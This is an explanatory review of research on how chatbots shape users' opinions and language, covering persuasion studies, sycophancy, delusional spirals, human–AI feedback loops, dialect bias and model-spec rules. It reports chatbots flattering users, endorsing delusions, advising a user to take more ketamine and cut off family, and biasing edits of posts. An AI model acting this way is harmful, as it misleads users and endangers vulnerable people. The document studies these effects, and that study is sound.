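Jiang and colleagues concluded from their debate experiment that people barely changed their opinions, but the figures imply a net movement of about half a point toward the standard chatbot's position, roughly an eighth of the scale's range. Hackenburg, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues found similar shifts.

The effect also looked small because Jiang and colleagues compared the chatbot with a written statement, which can also persuade people. In the 2025 political study, talking to GPT-4o moved people only 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale than reading its message did. That is about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily go undetected with fewer than a hundred people in each group.

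### What happens in ordinary use?

People seldom talk to chatbots that have secret instructions to change their minds. An ordinary chatbot asked about nuclear power will often give arguments on both sides, which may partly cancel out. But it still selects which arguments to include, as Bhat and colleagues point out, so it could influence which considerations users think of without recommending a conclusion. Their experiment can't show how strong this influence is because both of its assistants had obvious opinions.

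Opinions can also change after a conversation in which the chatbot takes no side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 31 percent of those who talked to a balanced chatbot changed their opinion. The figure was 33 percent when the chatbot reinforced the person's view and 59 percent when it always disagreed. The balanced chatbot may have helped some people think the question through, but some might have given a different answer the second time without any conversation.

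Chatbots could influence people less or more in ordinary use than in the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most people don't spend that long discussing a single policy with a chatbot, and many chatbots move toward the user's opinion, which leaves less difference between the two. But people may also return to the same chatbot every day and ask its advice on matters they haven't decided. Small shifts in opinion could then build up, or each could fade before the next.

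The two studies of drafting and editing come closest to ordinary use because their models weren't instructed to push a view. They show that people will put their names to text whose stance differs somewhat from what they would have written themselves. None of these experiments followed users of an ordinary chatbot for long enough to show whether people come to believe what such texts say.

A trial could test whether users move toward a chatbot's opinions by randomly giving people one of two popular chatbots that tend to answer certain questions differently. After six months, the researchers would ask everyone those questions, along with others on which the chatbots agree. If each group had moved toward its own chatbot's usual answers, the chatbots would almost certainly have caused the shift, even though nobody had told them to persuade anyone.

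## Do the two movements reinforce each other?

The two movements can reinforce each other within a single conversation. A chatbot that moves toward a user's opinion restates it in fluent prose, and a user who takes the reply as a second opinion grows surer of what they already thought. The same thing could happen across a population, because people learn from models and later models learn from people. Most of the evidence for that comes from simulations.

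### When an echo counts as evidence

Suppose Priya suspects that her neighbor is letting the air out of her tires. She gives it a 50 percent chance and describes the situation to a chatbot, which agrees with her. How much more confident she should become depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree if she was wrong.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her neighbor did something she suspects him of. She treats the chatbot as an independent judge that would agree with her 60 percent of the time if he did it and 40 percent of the time if he didn't. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and raises her confidence to 60 percent. If she keeps raising the subject and counts each new agreement the same way, her confidence reaches 69 percent after two agreements, 88 percent after five and 99 percent after twelve. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever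 the neighbor did, each agreement should multiply the odds by 1, leaving her confidence at 50 percent.

Helpful examples can mislead in the same way, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which uses a version of a classic puzzle. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" will feel more confident if a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, even though those numbers fit "any numbers going up" just as well.

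### Does agreement make people surer?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effect of agreeable advice, with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that affirmed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that affirmed them less often.

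People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. It made no difference whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether participants thought a person had written it.

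Participants gave these ratings only after getting the advice, and every group got advice of some kind. The affirming chatbot may therefore have made people surer, or the other one may have made them less sure. Either way, people who hear only agreement miss out on whatever doubt a more critical adviser would have raised.

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. The loop can continue beyond one conversation, because people return to the chatbot that agrees with them, and their approval may influence how developers train the next version.

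### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might have disagreed with him.

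*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. A language model labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own 78 percent of the time in a test sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of theirs.

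In the logs, each side also took up the other's theme. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was far more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages, and more likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

These logs can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues selected people who reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Someone already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely both to write romantic messages and to keep talking.

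Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to ask whether a spiral requires poor reasoning. Their simulated user starts out 50 percent confident of a claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes the claim, the more likely she is to state it. An impartial bot replies with a random relevant fact, while a sycophantic one picks whatever statement best supports her opinion, true or false. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the bot is impartial. As in Priya's case, each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5.

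The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99 percent sure of the falsehood with an impartial bot, but half of them did with a completely sycophantic one. The other half became sure of the truth for no better reason. A bot that made up random claims did less damage than a sycophantic one because its errors didn't depend on the user's opinion.

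Making the bot truthful reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, since it could still present only the facts that suited the user. Warning the user helped too. A warned user tries to work out how sycophantic the bot is, and if nearly every reply is flattery, she soon notices and stops learning from its replies. Milder sycophancy is harder to detect, so it still increased the rate of false certainty.

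The laws of probability keep the danger small, however, for a warned user who reasons perfectly. If she starts at 50 percent and has an accurate idea of how the bot might behave, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a slight increase in risk matters when so many people use chatbots.

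Real people reason less well than this simulated user, but they can ask a friend or look something up, while she hears only from the bot. The simulation therefore shows that sycophancy can cause a spiral, but not how often it does.

### How common are severe cases?

Nobody knows whether the two movements reinforce each other. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful.

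These counts cover only known cases, so they can't be turned into a rate. They omit people who never seek help or tell a journalist, and they include some who might have developed delusions without a chatbot. Even several thousand unreported cases would be well under one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025.

### From people to models and back

In the larger loop, developers train a model on human text. People read the model's output and pick up some of its habits, which then appear in their own writing and speech. Developers train later models on what these people write and say.

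*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes one round of such a loop, with an image classifier instead of a chatbot. Fifty people glanced at groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The classifier trained on their answers labeled groups "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

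New participants then judged faces and saw the program's answer after each of their own. Before they saw any of the program's answers, they had answered "more sad" 50 percent of the time. With the program, their initial answer was "more sad" 56 percent of the time on average and 61 percent by the end. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's, their judgments didn't drift.

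The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53 percent were "more sad", the faces would not help predict an answer, and the best strategy would be to say "more sad" every time. A program trained on such answers did that. When the researchers trained it on nearly perfect answers with the same slight excess of "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. If language models behave similarly, they should exaggerate human habits most where the surrounding text gives little reason to prefer one choice to another.

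In their experiment, Glickman and Sharot followed the bias from people to a program and on to other people. They didn't train a second program on the new participants' answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. In a related task, working with an accurate program made people's own judgments more accurate, so the loop isn't always harmful.

### One speaker who never gives way

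A chatbot starts each new conversation with its old preferences, so it is in effect a speaker who influences others but never changes. Yakura and colleagues simulated how such a speaker affects a network of people.

Their network has 2,000 speakers with about six neighbors each. Every speaker uses one of two synonyms, such as "delve" or "explore", and at first about 10 percent use "delve". At each step, a random speaker usually copies a random neighbor's word. Once in 200 steps, the speaker instead picks a word without copying, with a 10 percent chance of "delve". This keeps either word from taking over completely.

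After a while, the researchers add a hub that always says "delve" and is linked to between 0.5 and 10 percent of the speakers. In a comparison run, an ordinary speaker with six neighbors always says "delve" instead. The hub makes the word much more common than the ordinary speaker does, even among speakers with no link to the hub, because they copy the word from their neighbors.

The simulation shows how a chatbot could influence the speech of people who have never used one. But this result follows almost directly from the assumptions that speakers have no preference for either word and copy all their neighbors equally. The simulation also doesn't estimate how many real speakers would change how they speak.

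Researchers already worried that models trained on AI-written text would become less varied, but they expected fresh human language to limit the damage. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language will help less if people's own speech has absorbed the models' habits.

### Can small edits move a whole network?

Opinions could spread in a similar way if people let a model edit what they post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Although they instructed the models to preserve the original meaning, the edits tended to shift posts in particular directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism.

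A program scored each post by its confidence that the post was in favor. An edit that only made the writing clearer might change this score, but it should raise the scores of posts in favor and lower those of posts against. Clearer writing therefore doesn't easily explain why scores on both sides moved in the same direction.

To see what such edits might do over time, the researchers used a standard model of opinion change in which people keep some of their original opinion and take the rest from the posts they read. In an invented example, everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and gives their original opinion a weight of 30 percent. An AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 70. At first, everyone reads posts at 52 and moves to 51.4. The AI then raises their next posts from 51.4 to about 53.3. Opinions eventually settle at about 53.8, a total shift nearly twice as large as the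 AI's first edit of 2 points. With a weight of only 10 percent, they would settle at about 59.5.

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations like this on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60 percent of them using a Gemma model to edit their posts. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. That was the largest ratio across many settings, and the long-run shift could still be small if the shift from each edit was small enough. The simulated users also edited every post and never discounted what they read. The bias in the edits was observed in these models, but the change in public opinion was only simulated.

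### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the loop could leave a whole population certain of the same falsehood. In its mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. The users make their own observations, and the AI learns from the users' beliefs. Like Priya, each user then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own opinion.

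The outcome depends on a product:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI

If the number of users multiplied by both weights is at most 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth as observations accumulate. If it is above 1, the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the product from 0.81 to 1.21, which is enough to make the group settle on a wrong answer.

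Having millions of users may not help a chatbot cross that threshold, because an AI that learns from more people will probably give each one less weight. If it gives each of a million users a weight of one millionth, the product equals the weight users give the AI, which exceeds 1 only if they trust the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small GPT model play people who consult an authority that knows only what they believe. On all four topics tested, opinions moved close to one extreme. The simulated people had no other source of information, which made the shift harder to resist.

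To get evidence from real users, the researchers measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages in WildChat. It fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend bent downward at each of three switches to a new model version, as one would expect if each version repeated users' ideas back to them. But only two of six analyses that followed the most active users found a significant decline. People may also have used the new versions for different tasks, and they don't necessarily hold the ideas they mention to a chatbot. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

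### More alike and further apart

Echoing should keep users different, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone confirms opposite opinions. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, users who start with the same belief end up at opposite extremes. A shared model should make users more alike. Both can happen at once, because the two forces act mostly on different things:

| What appears in the reply | Where it mostly comes from | Likely effect on differences between users |
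|---|---|---|
| Opinions the user has stated | The user | They persist or grow |
| Names and terms the user has supplied | The user | They persist |
| General vocabulary and style | The model | They shrink |
| Points the user hadn't considered | The model | They shrink |

Suppose one parent tells a chatbot that school uniforms are a good idea and another says they are a bad one. The chatbot may support both, in the same polished prose, and bring up cost and bullying each time. The parents now disagree more firmly, but they use similar words and argue about the same two issues.

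The clearest evidence of homogenization (a loss of variety across a population) comes from writing. Holzwarth and colleagues found that vocabulary in biomedical papers became more alike across countries, and the essays in Bhat and colleagues' experiment covered a narrower range of topics. Homogenization is less evident where users supply the wording, as in the ChatGPT requests that Zhu and colleagues studied.

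This pattern fits the table, but the studies covered different people and tasks. A better test would follow the same users for months and measure whether their opinions drift apart while their vocabulary and arguments converge.

### What weakens the loop?

People can refuse to copy a chatbot's habits, as podcast speakers seem to have done with "delve", but only if they recognize those habits. Almost nobody in the "mug" and "cup" experiment noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

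Competition between models helps if the models differ. Models from different companies favor different words, so people who use different chatbots will pick up different habits. The models' opinions may differ less, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across the five model families. Companies can still make their models differ through instructions. The social network X has a feature that uses its Grok model to explain posts. When the researchers reproduced this feature, Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-abortion-rights ones. Most of that difference disappeared when they removed one instruction telling the model to challenge mainstream narratives.

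Retraining completes the loop when a new model learns from text that an older one influenced, but it also gives developers a chance to remove a habit, such as the overuse of "delve". Real models change every few months, unlike the unyielding speaker in Yakura and colleagues' simulation. A single word is easy to find and count, but a slight bias in how a model edits posts about gun control is much harder to notice. If nobody corrects it, the next model may learn it from the edited posts.

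## What does the spread of words show about influence on values?

The spread of AI-typical words is good evidence that people absorb some of the language chatbots produce, but weak evidence that they absorb chatbots' values. A word like "delve" expresses no opinion, and people can change their opinions without picking up new words. Experiments that measure opinions directly are therefore a much better guide to influence on values than word counts.

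### From "delve" to beliefs

Both teams that studied podcasts worry that more than vocabulary could spread. Yakura and colleagues ask which "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might spread in the same way. Anderson and colleagues describe a "seep-in" effect, in which repeated exposure leads people to adopt a word even though it did not reflect their own preference. They consider this fairly harmless for words but more serious if political or social beliefs can seep in too. Neither team claims to have shown that beliefs spread this way.

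The argument is that people pick up a chatbot's words without noticing, as nearly everyone seemed to in the "mug" and "cup" experiment, so by analogy they may pick up its values the same way. The spread of words supports this conclusion only if words and values are connected somehow. Adopting a word might be a sign that someone has read a lot of AI-written text, which could also influence their values. The word might itself express an opinion. Or adopting it might show that the person is easily influenced in general.

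### Words as a sign of exposure

Someone who starts saying "delve" has probably read AI-written text or talked to people who have. Chatbots can only influence the values of people who encounter their output, directly or secondhand, so the word is a sign that such influence is possible. But a programmer who reads a chatbot's explanations of code all day may pick up its vocabulary without ever seeing what it writes about moral questions such as the death penalty.

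Exposure can also make words and opinions change together even when neither affects the other. Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot a lot and another 100 use it a little. Among the heavy users, 50 pick up one of the chatbot's typical words and 40 move toward its opinion on some issue. The two changes are unrelated within each group, so 20 heavy users do both. Among the light users, 10 pick up the word, 10 move toward the chatbot's opinion and 1 does both. Across all 200 people, 21 of the 60 who picked up the word changed their opinion (35 percent), compared with 29 of the 140 who didn't (21 percent). Anyone who saw only these totals might conclude that the word had changed people's minds.

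Research on Brazilian soap operas shows how a marker of exposure can help identify what influenced people. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) uses the fact that Globo, the main producer of Brazilian soaps, reached different areas at different times. Women in areas that received Globo had significantly fewer children. The researchers used the names parents gave their children, along with the content of the soaps, as evidence that the soaps themselves, and not just television in general, had affected people's choices.

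Parents who name a baby after a soap opera character have clearly been watching the show, but the researchers needed data on births to know that families were getting smaller. The spread of AI-typical words is similar evidence of exposure to chatbots, but studies of these words have no separate data on whether people's values changed.

### Do the words themselves carry opinions?

Most AI-typical words don't commit the speaker to much. People on either side of a debate about nuclear power can "delve" into the evidence and "underscore" the risks or the benefits. Some, such as "meticulous" and "innovative", express approval, but the speaker still decides what to approve of. In the "mug" and "cup" experiment, people adopted words that carried no opinion.

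Some names, like "death tax", suggest a judgment, and such wording can affect how people answer questions. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Far more people say the country spends too little when asked about assistance to the poor. This doesn't show that the wording changed anyone's values, because "welfare" may remind people of particular programs they dislike.

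The poll also measures how people react to a phrase in a question, not whether they adopt it. Someone who says "death tax" in conversation may have picked up the opinion along with the phrase, or may have chosen the phrase because they already opposed the tax.

Conversely, a chatbot can influence opinions without distinctive wording. In the experiments on advice about personal conflicts, for example, agreeable replies influenced people just as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one.

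### Are people who copy words easily influenced?

People may differ in how readily they accept anything a chatbot offers. If so, those who adopt its words would also be the most likely to adopt its opinions, even when the words are neutral. The "mug" and "cup" experiment can't test this because it didn't measure opinions.

The autocomplete experiments come closer to showing influence on values, because opinions reportedly shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. If so, someone can reject a suggested sentence about the death penalty and still be swayed by its argument, and a count of borrowed words would not detect this influence.

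The people who readily adopt a partner's words are also likely to differ from those who readily adopt a partner's opinions. Priming and the wish to be understood can both lead people to copy words, but neither gives them a reason to agree. Giving up an opinion can also be harder than changing a word, since it may mean disagreeing with one's friends.

### The argument over television

Linguists have had a similar argument about whether television changes how people speak. In *Social media and Sociolinguistic Change*, Ilbury (2025) describes the evidence as less conclusive than journalists tend to assume. The linguist Peter Trudgill has called media influence irrelevant to language change, but Ilbury considers this position untenable now that so much communication is digital.

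The dispute is mainly about sounds and grammar. Sayers (2014), in *The mediated innovation model*, explains that linguists have accepted much more readily that the media spread words and catchphrases. Trudgill points out that New Zealanders have adopted seemingly American words, such as "flashlight" and "truck", while the two countries' vowels have kept diverging. If borrowed words are a poor guide even to the rest of a person's speech, they are probably a worse guide to the person's values.

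The best-known evidence for television's influence on speech comes from a study of 36 working-class adolescents and 12 adults in Glasgow. Some of the adolescents said "fink" for "think", a pronunciation typical of London, although most had little contact with Londoners. *Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) found that this pronunciation was more common among those who felt strongly engaged with *EastEnders*, a London soap opera. It was also linked to local street style and, less consistently, to having friends and family in England.

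The researchers measured the adolescents' attitudes as well as their speech. Trudgill had suggested in the 1980s that television might speed up a change in pronunciation by making people like the accent it came from. The project's final report, *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, found no evidence of this. Most of the adolescents watched *EastEnders*, but most disliked the London accent, and those who watched more often liked it less. Stuart-Smith (2017), in *Bridging the gap(s)*, adds that favorable attitudes toward London were linked only weakly, or not at all, to the new pronunciations. If the adolescents did pick up "fink" from television, they did so without liking London.

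It isn't certain that London programs changed how the adolescents spoke. The researchers warn in their final report that adolescents who already spoke this way may have chosen to watch the programs. When they returned to the younger groups a year later, their initial analysis showed that those who named *EastEnders* as their favorite program now said "fink" for "think" less than others did. A related change, saying "bruvver" for "brother", was also linked with television, but the link disappeared when the researchers left out one boy who used the new sound far more than anyone else.

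Trudgill also objected that people don't talk with a television, and that new ways of speaking spread through conversation. Sayers, in *Model answers*, replied that viewers can become so involved with characters that watching has some of the effects of a conversation. The objection doesn't apply to chatbots, because their users do talk with them. That makes it easier to believe that ChatGPT helped spread "delve", but it doesn't connect the word to anyone's values.

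Sayers also criticizes some researchers who found the same new expressions in distant countries and credited the media without collecting data on what the speakers watched. The same criticism applies to the podcast studies, which have no record of which speakers used ChatGPT, though the timing of the increase partly makes up for this. Inferring a change in values requires a further step, for which the studies have no data.

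*Understanding the role of broadcast media in sound change* describes a small experiment that had eighteen German teenagers learning English watch either a British or an American series every day for two weeks. Their pronunciation moved in the expected direction, for example in how often they pronounced the "r" in words like "car". A similar experiment could test whether attitudes toward Britain and America change along with pronunciation.

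### Moral language in ChatGPT conversations

Moral vocabulary should be closer to people's values than "delve" is. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) studied moral vocabulary in 15,881 WildChat conversations between people and ChatGPT. They compared these with 10,784 conversations in which two people chatted after receiving reading material. A program scored each message from 0 to 1 on each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, "You have to give respect to get respect" scored 0.97 for authority.

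ChatGPT's messages scored higher than its users' on all five moral concerns, while two people talking to each other had nearly equal scores. Users therefore read more moral language in their conversations with ChatGPT than they write.

Mitiaeva and Xiao then tested whether moral language in one message predicted how similar the next messages in the conversation would be. They averaged four kinds of similarity: shared vocabulary, function words, politeness markers such as "please", and emotional tone. Between people, more moral language about purity went with less similarity (a coefficient of −0.113), but when ChatGPT used more of it, similarity was greater (+0.160).

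These coefficients are on a log-odds scale, and the effects are small. If similarity would otherwise be 0.40, going from no purity language to the maximum would lower it to about 0.37 between people and raise it to about 0.44 with ChatGPT. Purity was the only one of the five concerns whose association with similarity clearly reversed between the two settings. Language about fairness and authority was associated with lower similarity in both, and language about care and loyalty had no clear association in either.

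Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that users move toward ChatGPT's moral frame when it brings up purity. Their measure can't establish this because it doesn't capture whether the user's reply contains any moral language, let alone whether the user agrees. Suppose ChatGPT writes that fasting purifies the body, and the user asks, "Why would fasting purify the body?" The user has repeated most of ChatGPT's words while challenging its claim.

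It's also unclear whose movement they measured. They describe it as the user's, but their formulas, taken literally, compare the user's reply with ChatGPT's next message, which would measure ChatGPT's movement toward the user.

The subject of the conversation may explain the result too. Someone who asks for a story about a desecrated temple will get plenty of purity language, and may then ask for a sequel in which priests cleanse the temple. People in the comparison conversations weren't asking each other for stories. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for changes of topic and message length, but neither check removes this difference between the two settings. The data are also correlational, and all the chatbot conversations come from GPT models.

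Researchers could test for influence on values more directly by applying the convergence score to users' moral words, such as "impure", but they would still need to ask the users what they believe.

### Why values are harder to trace

People could connect "delve" with ChatGPT, and some apparently stopped saying it. A change in values has no similar sign linking it to chatbots. Suppose chatbots made many people slightly more inclined to put individual choice ahead of family duty. One person might visit a parent less often, another might move abroad, and each could give reasons that had nothing to do with a chatbot. A poll might detect the overall change, but the results would look much the same if films, laws or generational change had caused it.

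If AI-typical words disappeared, that would therefore be no more informative about chatbots' influence on values than their spread is. Companies could train their models to stop using all of these words while people asked the models for more advice than ever.

### What would better evidence look like?

The most useful study would follow the same people's AI use, speech and opinions over time. Anderson and colleagues propose tracking AI use and word choice this way, and a regular survey could measure opinions too. Researchers would also need to assign chatbots at random, because people may choose one that already suits their views.

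Suppose researchers gave regular users one of several versions of the same chatbot for a year, after telling them that the versions differ. Each version would say either "estate tax" or "death tax", give more space to arguments either for or against the tax, and say either "mug" or "cup", with each of these chosen independently and at random. Every month, participants would record an unscripted conversation with a friend and answer a survey with a few questions about the tax hidden among many others. The survey would use neither name for the tax, since the wording could affect the answers.

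| Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| People pick up the chatbot's words, but their opinions don't change | Words can spread without opinions |
| Opinions follow the chatbot's arguments, but speech doesn't change | Counting words misses an influence on opinions |
| Opinions follow the name for the tax, whichever arguments people saw | The name itself carries an opinion |
| People who pick up "mug" or "cup" also move furthest toward the chatbot's arguments | Copying neutral words is a sign of openness to influence, or of heavy use |
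| Neither speech nor opinions change | Any effect is too small for the study to detect |

Records of how much each person used the chatbot would help to separate the effect of openness to influence from that of heavy use. If people who copied "mug" changed their opinions more than equally heavy users who didn't, the spread of neutral words would be a useful warning sign of influence on opinions, even though the words didn't cause the change.

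The study would have to be large. In the persuasion experiment that followed people for five to ten months, the remaining effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 16 × (30/2)², or 3,600 people per group. Adjusting for each person's initial rating would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. With only a few hundred people, finding no change would be very weak evidence that opinions had stayed the same.

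A cheaper study could use existing recordings to track words that carry a stance. Researchers could choose pairs of terms that refer to roughly the same thing but suggest different judgments, such as "climate change" and "climate crisis". They could have models edit texts from before ChatGPT, see which term each model tends to substitute for the other, and check whether unscripted speech shifts toward that term. News and political campaigns affect the use of these terms much more than they affect the use of "delve", so a shift after ChatGPT's release wouldn't be convincing evidence of chatbot influence by itself. The evidence would be more convincing if a new version of a model switched terms and its users then made the same switch in their speech, while people using other models didn't.

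If studies found that chatbots spread loaded terms as well as neutral ones, that still wouldn't show that speakers had adopted the judgment behind a term, since people also use terms out of habit or to mock them. If only neutral words spread, people would seem to resist words that conflict with their beliefs, and the rise of "delve" would be even weaker evidence of a change in values.

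## How should a chatbot adapt to its user?

A chatbot should adapt its explanations to its user, but not what it presents as true. Reusing someone's words can make an explanation easier to remember, while a clumsy response to someone's dialect can be insulting. Adapting is hard when style and substance can't be separated because the available words imply a position.

### What users gain from hearing their own words

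Suppose Nora asks how to move a "folder" and the chatbot explains how to move a "directory". She has to work out that the two words mean the same thing before she can follow the instructions.

*The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations* (2023) describes an experiment with 179 people. Some talked to an agent that reused their words as it explained something, others talked to one that avoided their words, and a control group had no dialogue. People who talked to the agent that reused their words remembered more of the explanation than either other group.

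This may overstate what matching would add to an ordinary chatbot. An agent that deliberately avoids Nora's words is harder to follow than one that pays no attention to them, so part of the difference may come from avoidance making the agent worse. The control group can't be used to measure that part, because it lacked the whole conversation.

Matching a user's language can also make a task feel easier. In a test with 75 people, *Talk to me on my level linguistic alignment for chatbots* found that a chatbot that imitated its users' language reduced their frustration and made the task seem like less work. In *Measuring and implementing lexical alignment*, Srivastava, Wentzel and colleagues conclude from a review of the literature that matching helps when people talk to agents, as it does when they talk to each other. But most earlier agents inserted the user's words into prepared templates.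 Language models already repeat many of their users' words, so further matching may help less.

Developers can control how closely a chatbot matches its user's language. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo drafted an agent's replies and a person corrected them. The model then rewrote each reply to use either as many or as few of the user's words and idioms as possible, and the two versions differed significantly in how closely they matched the user's language.

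Schaaij and colleagues want to build a voice agent for Dutch people with dementia, who often have trouble finding words. Such a person may say too little in one conversation for an agent to learn from, so the researchers tried building a vocabulary profile in advance. They used interviews with 38 veterans, mostly aged 75 to 95, and checked each profile against what the same person said later.

Two of their measures are recall, the share of the profile's words that the person uses again, and coverage, the share of the person's later vocabulary that the profile contains. If 40 words from a 50-word profile turn up in a later stretch of talk with 400 different words, recall is 40/50, or 80 percent, and coverage is 40/400, or 10 percent. A longer profile usually has higher coverage but lower recall, because it includes more words the person rarely repeats. The best compromise was a profile of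 about 50 words from ten minutes of speech.

The researchers did not select speakers with dementia or test an agent that used the profiles, so the benefit to patients has not been shown. An agent also should not copy everything about how a person speaks. People with dementia tend to use fewer nouns and more pronouns, and an agent that did the same would say "put it in there" when "put the milk in the fridge" is clearer. The agent should still use the person's own word for the fridge, if they have one.

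The same caution applies whenever a user uses the wrong word. If Nora says her laptop is out of "memory" when its disk is full, a chatbot that repeats the word may lead her to buy the wrong part. The chatbot should tell her once that the problem is storage, and then use "storage" from then on.

Schaaij and colleagues also report that matching improves people's impression of an agent. That is a weaker argument for matching, because people in the experiments on personal advice also had more trust in the chatbot that took their side.

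### When the user's English isn't standard

Some users get worse replies because of how they write. In 2024, Eve Fleisig and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with messages from native speakers of standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties, including Nigerian, Indian, Jamaican and African American English. Native speakers rated the replies to the eight other varieties 15 percent worse for condescension, 25 percent worse for demeaning content and 9 percent worse for comprehension than the replies to the two standard varieties.

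Asking the models to imitate the writer's style did not fix this. The imitations showed less understanding of the message and were especially prone to stereotypes. Like a nurse who uses baby talk with a mentally sharp eighty-year-old, the models were adapting to an idea of a group rather than to the person.

Those models are old. Kou and colleagues found more recently that chatbots seldom imitate dialect grammar, but this doesn't show whether chatbots still understand some speakers less well or talk down to them.

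Many speakers may even prefer a chatbot with a low matching score. Someone who writes in Jamaican English may find a reply in standard English natural and a company's imitation of Jamaican grating. Others may want a reply in their own variety, and a chatbot can provide one when they ask. Either way, the answer should be as accurate, detailed and respectful as the one a speaker of standard English gets. Researchers could test this by sending the same request in several varieties and having speakers of each judge the replies.

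A chatbot should not assume that a user who writes with nonstandard spelling needs a simpler explanation. An engineer can write "dis code nah work" and want a technical answer.

### What developers say they want

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model shouldn't shape its answers to please the user. It should be objective by default, but may argue for one side on request. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that the model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint by guessing at the user's preferences. A model should therefore give the conservative case against a tax to a user who asks for it, but shouldn't change its answer just because a user sounds conservative.

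A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how earlier conversations and saved memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing the limits in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), writes that the model shouldn't read too much into a user's history or let it override the details of a request.

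OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already committed the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The new version covers a subtler danger, in which a model trying to help "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a user about to send an angry email might regret it later. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

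Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a chatbot follows a rule such as "be objective unless the user asks for a side." Good character might work better in situations that the rule writers didn't foresee, but people will disagree more about whether a particular reply shows it.

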